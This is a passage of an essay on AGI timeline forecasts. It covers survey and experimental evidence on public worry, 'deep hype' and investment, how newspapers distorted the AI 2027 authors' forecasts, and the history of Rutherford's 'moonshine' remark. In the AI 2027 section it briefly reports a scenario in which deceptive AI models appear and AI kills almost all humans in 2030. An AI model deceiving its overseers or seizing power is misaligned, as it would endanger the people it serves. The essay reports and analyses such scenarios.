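Someone can be near-term on one of these and long-term on another. A researcher who asks whether today's surveillance software could keep a dictatorship in power for a century is studying existing systems and a distant, extreme effect. People can easily overlook such a question if everyone belongs to one of the two camps.

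*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse through its effects on society and politics, even if nobody ever builds AGI. The paper describes ways this might happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It therefore shows that the camps' subjects overlap, but not how much.

Recent forecasts have made the labels "near-term" and "long-term" even less useful. A person who expects AGI in 2028 and works on "long-term" risks is looking two years ahead, while a "near-term" researcher who studies how AI tutors affect children's later careers may have to look twenty years ahead.

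### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

The near-term camp's complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is partly a claim about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps, including the premise that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. To support the complaint, a critic has to show that hype and investment rose, that the talk caused the rise, and that the rise drew attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the timing: ChatGPT attracted money to AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk.

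Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

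The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

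One result fits the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. There was no such difference in the third experiment, which was larger.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about institutions. The main results come from separate ratings, so a participant can rate every risk as serious, while a committee with limited time has to choose which risks to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory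 attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

### When the public expects AGI

Any effect of an AGI date also depends on what people expected before they heard it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults from the second half of 2024. The survey asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and if so, when.

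| Expected date | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligence beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–20 years | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Most respondents thought AI would never do every job, an option that the AI Impacts surveys exclude when they fit curves to researchers' answers. The Swedish paper's abstract describes respondents as expecting AGI in more than 20 years, but only 5.4% gave that answer. Of the 28% who thought AI would ever do every job, nearly half expected it within ten years. The survey suggests that most of the public doesn't expect AGI at all and a minority expects it fairly soon, so an average date would describe neither group.

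More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job as well as a human. A machine could be beyond human control without being able to do every job, but respondents may have found uncontrollable superintelligence easier to imagine. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question about jobs resembles the AI Impacts one about full automation of labour, and that this wording may have made respondents more sceptical. Only about a quarter of the people they invited took part, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer.

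In the US, by contrast, the median adult expects AI to become general in its capabilities soon, and to reach human-level and then superhuman intelligence shortly afterwards, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, a Sentience Institute post. These terms were deliberately left undefined, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as "general" could reasonably give a date next year. The Swedish question was about robots doing every job, and a respondent could reasonably answer "never" to that. The gap between the surveys may therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the two countries.

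### Whether an earlier date worries people more

Campaigners and sceptics often assume that people will worry more about AGI if they think it is close. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a version of this assumption in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that experts predicted advances in machine learning and robotics that could replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing. The predicted date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group received no forecast.

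Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried about losing work. They also gave their views on policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

The earlier dates generally did not change participants' worry or their support for these policies, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those participants were modestly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more likely to support any of the policies.

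One sentence in UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious. This conflicts with the abstract and with a later passage in the release, which reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption.

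This explanation is plausible, since 2026 was less than two years away at the time. But a significant result for 2060 and none for 2026 doesn't show that the later date worried people more. That would require a significant difference between the two groups. It's safer to conclude that hearing about mass automation made people somewhat more concerned, whatever the date.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, so a comparison of two groups had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the date on worry, but not against a very small one.

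People's policy views can change when information about automation is more personal. In Golin and Rauh's study of the US workforce, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, learning the probability of job loss in their own occupation changed how much tax and how many government handouts participants wanted. A nurse may find the odds for nurses easier to act on than a date for AI in general. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that personal relevance was the reason.

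### Psychological distance

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about events that are distant in time or space, that happen to other people, or that seem unlikely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A guest thinks about love and celebration a year beforehand, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before.

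By analogy, people might think about the future of humanity if told AGI will arrive in 2060, and about next year's rent if told 2027. The analogy depends on the theory being right, and Calderon and colleagues' own results cast doubt on it. Seventy-eight laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, about a quarter of whom took part in a repeat of a well-known 1998 experiment on distance in time. The original experiment had a very large effect of 0.92 standard deviations. In the repeat, the effect was 0.08, and the results for distance in space and for likelihood were also close to zero.

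Defenders of the theory have replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive or weren't native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some of the attempts to make an event seem near or far were weak or confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of distance in time. Poor attention could weaken a real effect, but it would have to be very poor to explain a fall from 0.92 to 0.08, so the original figure was probably much too high even if the effect exists.

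The replication was about abstract thinking and didn't test whether people act. Even supporters of the theory shouldn't assume that a nearer date makes people more willing to act. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* points out that, by the theory's own logic, nearness should change how people decide and needn't make them keener to act.

The best evidence on whether making a threat feel closer changes people's views and actions comes from research on climate change, and the results are mixed. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence and finds that most people already see climate change as happening now and nearby, and that making it seem closer didn't reliably lead to more action. However, *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*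 cites a study of 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 ways of changing people's minds. Making climate change feel closer did the most to persuade people that it threatens society. A different exercise, which encouraged people to feel connected to future generations, did the most to increase support for climate policy.

*Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation*, a German study, reports that distance from the consequences made participants less willing to take low-cost measures against climate change. Surveys consistently find this pattern for distance in space and between social groups, but earlier experiments had produced conflicting results.

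People can see the effects of climate change in floods and heat waves, but most Swedes in the 2024 survey didn't expect AI ever to do every job. A campaigner would probably achieve more with such people by explaining why AGI could happen at all than by telling them it will come in 2027 instead of 2060.

### How a promised date can help to fulfil itself

Voters may pay little attention to an AGI date, but investors, engineers and officials have stronger reasons to act on one. Sociologists have studied how ideas about the future, correct or not, affect what people do. Suckert (2022) surveys this research in *Back to the Future. Sociological Perspectives on Expectations, Aspirations and Imagined Futures* and describes the field as diverse and still scattered.

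In 1965, for example, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chip companies and their suppliers came to treat the prediction as a schedule. Each invested in the next generation because it expected the others to be ready on time, which helped the prediction come true.

An earlier date for AGI could make a company's promise of it more valuable to investors, even if the technology is the same. Suppose a company persuades investors that it will have AGI in five years rather than 20. For an investor who wants a return of 20% a year, a payment of $1 billion in five years is worth about $400 million today, which is about 15 times the $26 million that the same payment in 20 years would be worth.

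The money pays for chips and salaries. Engineers who believe the date may leave other jobs to join, since few people want to miss the most important project of their careers. Rival companies hear the same date and spend more too. If the extra spending speeds up research, AGI arrives earlier than it would have without the promise. Amodei's forecast for 2026–2027 depended on somebody spending tens of billions of dollars, and it was also a reason to spend them.

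A date can also affect regulation. If a government believes AGI is close and a rival country may build it first, it may see every safety rule as a delay. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Large technology companies backed the plan and President Trump endorsed it, and its supporters justified it by the need to stay competitive.

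Predicting an early date for AGI can also make an early arrival less likely. If the date passes without AGI, disappointed investors may withdraw money that the research still needs. A date that frightens people may lead governments to slow development. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but members of the group want one. If they get it and AGI does not arrive in 2027, the forecast will look wrong even though it had the effect they hoped for, and nobody will be able to check whether AGI would have arrived without the slowdown.

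It is hard to say how much money AGI dates have attracted. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at the time the largest funding round for a private technology company, with AGI research as an explicit purpose. But OpenAI also had a very popular product in ChatGPT, and investors might have paid almost as much for its customers alone. Measuring the date's effect on investment would require comparing companies with similar products and revenue that had promised AGI at different times, and there are too few of them.

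### The "deep hype" account

Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product arrives and disappoints people. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI produces "deep hype", which lasts much longer because its promises are about transforming civilisation at some indefinite time. Nobody can check these promises now, so they can keep attracting money and attention for years.

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that AGI's promoters present it as both near and distant. In his view, making it seem imminent pushes investors to hurry and governments not to interfere, while making it seem decades off prevents anyone from holding the promoters to account for its absence. He adds that changes in the dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies.

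He supports this with a list of statements, including Altman's "a few thousand days" and Amodei's "as early as 2026". In 2011 DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In 2025 Hassabis said AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

The list shows that the leaders of AI companies disagree, but not that any of them changed a date to suit a funding round. Showing that would require comparing each speaker's successive dates with when their company was raising money. Legg's forecast is an especially poor example of a shifting date, because he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2023.

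An honest forecaster with a range as wide as Ord's can also describe AGI as both near and distant. A speaker misleads by giving investors only the early end and critics only the late end, rather than giving every audience the whole range. Amodei's essay at least mentioned both ends.

Hassabis moved his date for AGI much closer during 2026. New evidence is a plausible explanation, because the AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI, also moved its dates much earlier that year, citing measurements of AI progress. Hassabis may also have had a commercial reason, as the deep-hype account would suggest.

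Some of the companies' promises can be checked. For example, Greenblatt's test of Anthropic's prediction has a deadline in July 2027. The deep-hype account fits "a few thousand days" much better than it fits Anthropic's prediction.

### Companies that call for restraint

Several companies that announced early dates have also stressed the dangers, which one would expect them to play down if the dates were meant only to attract money and avoid rules. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Altman also warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI.

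OpenAI's 2018 charter links a near date to restraint. The company promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Belsunces Gonçalves explains this kind of evidence by arguing that executives who testify, sign open letters and propose safety rules gain influence over regulation and present themselves as the people who should be in charge. Warnings can serve as advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. But if calls for less regulation and calls for more both count as evidence of deep hype, no statement could count against his account. Actions that cost a company money would be a better test, but OpenAI's promise will cost it money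 only if somebody invokes it.

He also gets the order of events wrong in his paper. He writes that an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems appeared six days after Altman's testimony, but he dates the letter to 22 March 2023 and the testimony to 16 May. By those dates, the letter came almost two months before the hearing and can't have been a response to it.

Forecasts of near dates don't always come with requests for lenient rules. In its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic said to expect powerful AI soon and used that forecast to argue for tighter export controls and government testing of AI models. It also used the forecast to argue for a rapid expansion of electricity supply, which would help the company grow.

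Distant dates can be useful to a company that wants to avoid regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves himself recalls how businesses encouraged uncertainty about tobacco and climate change to delay government action. An AI company following that example would tell politicians that AGI is speculative and far away. Telling them that AGI was two years off and might be dangerous would give them a reason to intervene.

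### Early believers and interested sceptics

Some people settled on early dates for AGI before they could profit from them. Legg told Patel that he had formed his view in about 2001, after reading a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Kokotajlo published a scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. When he left the company in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

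Neither case fits the idea that money creates the belief. The belief may instead lead people to the money, because someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to start or join a company trying to build it. This would make executives' dates earlier than average even if every executive were sincere. Because people who expected AGI in 2100 mostly chose other work, there is also reason not to treat the executives' agreement as independent evidence.

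Speakers may have interests other than money. The AI Futures Project became well known for predicting rapid progress, and its reputation would suffer if progress were slow. A speaker can also exaggerate for a good cause, as Hassabis's comments on his own urgent language suggest.

Sceptics have interests too. When Ng compared fears about AI to overpopulation on Mars, he was leading research at a company that had nothing to gain from public alarm. Goertzel, who criticised OpenAI's Astra, runs his own AGI project on different principles and opposes regulating AGI. Researchers who study the present harms of AI compete with those who study extinction risk for some of the same grants and newspaper coverage. Academics who study hype also have a stake in their field, which held its first conference in September 2025 at the university where Belsunces Gonçalves works.

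A speaker's policy position also can't be inferred from their date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, testified at the same Senate hearing as Altman. He told the senators that AGI was not close, despite the media hype, and still asked them for strict regulation of AI. He had present systems in mind, so his case for new rules would have been the same whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

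## How news reports change a forecast

Most people hear about AGI forecasts from journalists, who have to fit them into a headline and a few paragraphs. The forecast behind *AI 2027* is a good one to trace through news reports because its authors have published what they believed at each stage and responded to the coverage.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a story in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and AI kills almost all humans in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and humanity survives. Eli Lifland recalls on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem more confident than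 they were.

AI 2027 depicts AGI arriving earlier than its team's median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so Lifland thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2030. However, everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely single year or close to it, and it had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024.

Some of the first coverage kept this uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten subtitled its launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On the *New York Times* programme Interesting Times, Ross Douthat told his audience that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". A *New York Times* column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opens with "The year is 2027" and describes Chinese spies and deceptive AI models. Readers don't learn until the second paragraph that a nonprofit imagined these scenarios.

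### From "around 2030" to 2034

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029 in August, and in November he wrote on X that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Lifland's median moved to 2033 in July, after the group corrected its model, and to 2035 in November. The Marketing AI Institute reported a new "consensus" that AGI would arrive around 2030, although the two medians were about five years apart. Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the scenario from the start, complained that the US had built national policy around a flawed timeline.

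On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, with a website where visitors could change the settings. Several newspapers wrote about it in January. The Irish Examiner also ran the *Guardian*'s article, under the title *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the article, the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in "the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027", and their forecast put superintelligence in 2034. The reporter did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

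The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also correctly described 2027 as the most likely year. But it gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence and called this "about a three-year delay", although the scenario had placed superintelligence in late 2027, roughly seven years earlier. Three years is the gap between 2027 and "around 2030", Kokotajlo's date for AGI. The reporter also presented Kokotajlo's post on X as an explanation of the new model, but Kokotajlo had written it at least a month before the model came out.

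Sheridan (2026) wrote in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*, that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". Neither of the scenario's endings contains this event. The date seems to combine the month the scenario came out with the year in its title. Sheridan added that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034 but didn't know whether or when AI would destroy humanity, which makes it sound as if he had once known. According to Lifland, many of the authors had estimated a close to 50% chance that an AI with its own goals would kill everyone, and his own estimate is lower.

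Other writers then worked from the news reports and introduced new mistakes. The *Guardian*'s reporter had written that AI kills everyone "by mid-2030" in one possible ending. The version on TechCentral.ie changed this to "by the mid-2030s", which puts the extinction about five years later. Capacity's *former openai researcher pushes back agi timeline*, which cites "multiple outlets", describes 2027 as the scenario's "central estimate", a phrase most readers would take to mean the median.

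### The three errors

On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project replied to the articles and described three kinds of error.

The group complained that articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, and pointed out that *AI 2027* itself mentions their uncertainty several times. The complaint clearly applies to Sheridan's article. It is less fair to the *Guardian*, whose reporter included the main caveat, although the article opens by saying that AI will take longer than Kokotajlo "initially predicted".

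Several articles also compared a mode with a median. The old date, 2027, was the most likely year, while the new dates were what the model gave with every setting at its median value. Such a comparison can suggest a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. The invented forecaster from earlier had a mode of 2.2 years and a median of six, so a reporter who heard the mode one day and the median the next could announce that AGI had slipped by almost four years.

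The third error was attributing Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. The model's website showed dates based on Lifland's settings because he was the model's first author. A note beside the graphs explained this, but journalists reported the dates as Kokotajlo's. Lifland thinks this was probably because Kokotajlo is better known. The 2034 date wasn't quite Lifland's own forecast either, because he adjusts for things the model leaves out. A few weeks later he put his median for superintelligence at about 2036.

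The table compares the reported delay with the changes in the authors' own forecasts.

| Forecast | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as newspapers reported it | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |

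The first row concerns a more advanced milestone than the others, so the comparison is rough. But the authors had moved their dates later, and a headline about a delay of two or three years would have been fair.

The group accepted some of the blame. It said comparing a mode with a median was wrong but "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It published a table of both, added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*, and changed the website to show dates based on Kokotajlo's settings. It also told readers that it had written to each publication. Only one had replied, and it denied any error in its article.

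### Objections to the title

Lifland thinks the name *AI 2027* was one reason people paid more attention to the date than the team had expected. Some readers focused on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast. He still thinks the effect was good overall, because many people came to see that AGI could arrive quickly.

One reader who knew the authors' medians asked why they hadn't set the story in 2029 or 2030. The reader said that choosing the most likely year felt "a bit disingenuous" and feared that once 2027 had passed, people would call the authors idiots and miss the point of the scenario. A co-author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was acceptable, as long as the authors were open about it.

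Another reader defended the choice by comparing the scenario to a project plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months but, when asked to write out the steps, produce a plan that takes four. The other two months are for delays that nobody can name in advance. A scenario is also written step by step, so it tends to finish before its authors' median date.

This is a good reason to put dates in the story but a weaker reason to put the year in the title, because many people read only the title. The co-author's condition of openness also matters, since the group later admitted that its medians had been hard to find. One author has since said that the team chose the title by survey and that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

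The group's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was published in July 2026. It calls for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, explain that it is a proposal, not a prediction. Someone who saw only the titles of the two scenarios could easily conclude that the group had moved its forecast from 2027 to 2040.

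### When the dates moved earlier

In April 2026, three months after the stories about a delay, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier. Their post began, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Lifland's median for an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, a slightly bigger change than Kokotajlo's. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's at around the middle of 2029.

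Besides the test results, they cited the popularity of AI coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who still expected AI research to be automated even sooner.

This change seems to have received far less attention than the delay. Two small specialist sites reported it: AI Productivity, in *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), and gentic.news, in *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*. Both compared Kokotajlo's old median with his new one, which several national newspapers had failed to do in January. But gentic.news mistook "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median" for the name of the milestone.

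There is no sign that the newspapers that reported the delay also reported the change in April. The January story may have been easier to tell because a well-known expert was retreating from a frightening prediction, and headlines such as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) could present this as good news. The April post concerned a milestone that few people had heard of.

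As a result, anyone who relied on large newspapers could have gone on believing that the group's latest forecast was 2034. On 12 October 2026, Voss wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss dated the change to January but left out the April change and the smaller one in August, both of which made the dates earlier.

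By then, almost everything in the sentence was wrong. Voss presented 2027 as Kokotajlo's median, but it had been his most likely year. The sentence also gave 2034 as his median for AGI, when it had been a date for superintelligence calculated with Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's actual median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and had since moved earlier again.

Voss then used the supposed delay as evidence that experts were losing confidence in early dates, writing that Kokotajlo "isn't alone in that reassessment". Voss quoted several experts who were sceptical of early dates, but Kokotajlo was a poor example because his group's last two updates had both moved its dates earlier.

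### How relative dates go stale

A forecast such as "within two years" makes sense only if the reader knows when it was made. In May 2026 NDTV, an Indian news channel, published an article about Demis Hassabis's prediction that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. A summary at the top added that Elon Musk "forecasts AGI arrival even sooner, possibly within the next two years".

As evidence, the article later quotes Musk as saying in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come "next year, within two years". It gives the year but treats the quotation as his current view. Counting from the article's date instead of 2024 makes the forecast about two years too late.

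| Musk's words | Counted from 2024 | Counted from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Next year" | 2025 | 2027 |
| "Within two years" | By some time in 2026 | By May 2028 |

When the article appeared, the first of Musk's dates had passed and the second had passed or was about to. A reader who worked out the dates could have asked whether his prediction had failed. The summary instead attributed to him a new prediction he hadn't made, and used it to show that he was more optimistic than Hassabis. He may well have been, but a quotation from 2024 can't show what he thought in 2026.

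Repeating old quotations in this way can also make a forecaster look evasive. If journalists keep reusing "within two years", Musk will seem to postpone AGI every year, even if he has said nothing new. The honest forecaster described earlier also moved their median later over the years, but they did so by recalculating it, not because someone repeated an old quotation.

Reporters can prevent this by adding the calendar year, as NDTV did for Hassabis. Its article gives his forecast both as "3-4 years" and as 2029 or 2030, so someone who reads it in 2028 will still know which years he meant.

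### Keeping a record of forecasts

Some forecasters and researchers keep trackers, which are dated lists of predictions. A tracker makes it harder to pass off an old statement as a new one. But people rarely describe the same event the same way twice, so whoever compiles the list has to convert their statements to a common form before anyone can compare them.

A record that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 shows how news changed two forecasters' median dates for AGI. It lists Kokotajlo's dates from 2018 onwards and Lifland's from 2021, with a quotation or a reason for most changes. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2070 to 2027 before rising again, and Lifland's fell from 2060 to 2031.

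Some conversions are simple. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time, and the record lists this as 2027. If he named only a year, the group counts it as the middle of that year. This rule can make his forecast appear to change when it may not have. In August 2025 his median was about the end of 2029, which the group plots as the start of 2030. In November he gave "around 2030", which the group plots as the middle of 2030. The graph therefore shows a half-year delay, although both phrases could describe the same belief.

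The earliest entries involve more guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the group suggests, with a question mark, that his median may have been about 2070. That estimate depends on the shape of his distribution. If it were as wide as the invented forecaster's, a 30% chance by 2040 would give a median of about 2055. By early 2020 he had raised his chance to 40%, and the group estimates a median of 2050. The 20-year fall on the graph is therefore based on a rise of ten percentage points in the probability he stated.

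Kokotajlo's entries also forecast different events, including high-level machine intelligence, a "point of no return", the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs, and an intelligence explosion. All of them appear on one line labelled AGI. This does little harm if he expected these events close together, but a tracker that treated other people's forecasts the same way could be badly wrong. Someone might, for example, expect remote jobs to be automated decades before AI can match the best experts at everything.

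Adding a fixed number of years to a forecast for one milestone can also give the wrong date for another. In early 2026 Lifland's median was 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. These figures differ because he gave some probability to very long waits, both before the first milestone and between the two. A tracker that added 1.25 years to 2032 would put his AGI median in 2033, about two years too early. Lifland used a similar shortcut himself in April 2025, when he added a year to his median for a superhuman coder to get an AGI date of 2031.

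Assumptions can also change between entries. In August 2026 the group decided that its dates would assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowdown. Until then, its written explanations had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, although some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. If a tracker joins dates from before and after this change in a single line, part of any move towards earlier dates may come from the new assumption.

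## The argument from atomic energy

People who distrust experts' dates for AGI often bring up atomic energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago. Writers on AI often add stories about two other physicists, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and about the aircraft inventor Wilbur Wright. Some of these stories are much better supported than others, and even the true ones can't show that AGI is near.

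### What Rutherford ruled out

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, used a particle accelerator, then a new kind of machine, to fire protons at lithium. Some of the lithium nuclei split in two, and each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, one newspaper said the discovery might multiply the world's electrical power by 160.

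That number probably compares the energy from one split nucleus with the energy of the one proton that split it, and leaves out all the protons that missed. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, a history of what scientists expected from atomic energy, report that only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. Each hit released about 17 million electron volts (MeV). If each proton carried 1 MeV, the sum is:

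energy in ÷ energy out = (100,000,000 × 1 MeV) ÷ 17 MeV ≈ 6,000,000

For the machine to break even, one proton in 17 would have had to hit. No likely improvement to the machine could have raised the hit rate that far.

Rutherford spoke about this work on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called the process a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine.

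Other reports worded the remark differently. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford spoke only of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The *Nature* report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), left out this qualification, as did a press cable that reached New Zealand, Rutherford's home country. The Ashburton Guardian's *SPLITTING THE ATOM* (1933) printed the cable under the headline "Ideas prove moonshine", and the Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) used "A theory exploded".

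| Report | What Rutherford called moonshine | Limited to present methods? |
|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, in *Advent calendar #23* | Looking for power in the transformation of atoms | Partly: it mentions "these processes" |
| Version in Badash and colleagues | Claiming that people can use atomic energy with present means and knowledge | Yes |
| *Atomic Transmutation* | Expecting power from the transmutation of atoms | No |
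| Ashburton Guardian | Hoping that splitting the atom would release the energy of nature | No |

The cable also claimed that scientists had split the atom into at least 80 constituents. Rutherford had apparently mentioned that chemists knew of about 80 elements, and someone at the news agency seems to have misunderstood him.

If the longer version is accurate, Rutherford was right, because nobody gets power by firing protons at lithium. *Advent calendar #23* compares the idea to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory to fuel an engine. In the shorter versions, his remark is a claim about atomic energy in general, which proved false, though later than the usual story suggests. Rutherford was talking about a source of power, and no reactor generated electricity until 1951, 18 years after the speech.

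### Whether Rutherford meant it

In a 2011 article, which *Advent calendar #23* summarises, the historian John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford saw how neutrons might release nuclear energy and feared a terrible new weapon. On this view, his later dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" that prospect.

Some of Rutherford's other remarks fit this theory. In 1916 he said in public that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes this fear. Around 1930 Rutherford approached Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and suggested that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence.

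But Rutherford was also sceptical in private. He told an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that large-scale atomic disintegration, if feasible, would have happened long ago on a planet as old as ours, and that he slept soundly. He had no obvious reason to mislead Smithells. He also said in a public lecture in January 1936 that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy. He is unlikely to have mentioned this in public if he was trying to hide the danger.

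Badash and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that wild speculation in the press irritated Rutherford. This seems more likely, though Jenkin's theory would better explain the approach to Hankey. If Jenkin is right, the moonshine speech is a poor example of an expert's mistake. It would instead show that experts may not believe what they say in public, and nobody can use insincere statements to estimate how often experts are wrong.

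### When Szilard had his idea

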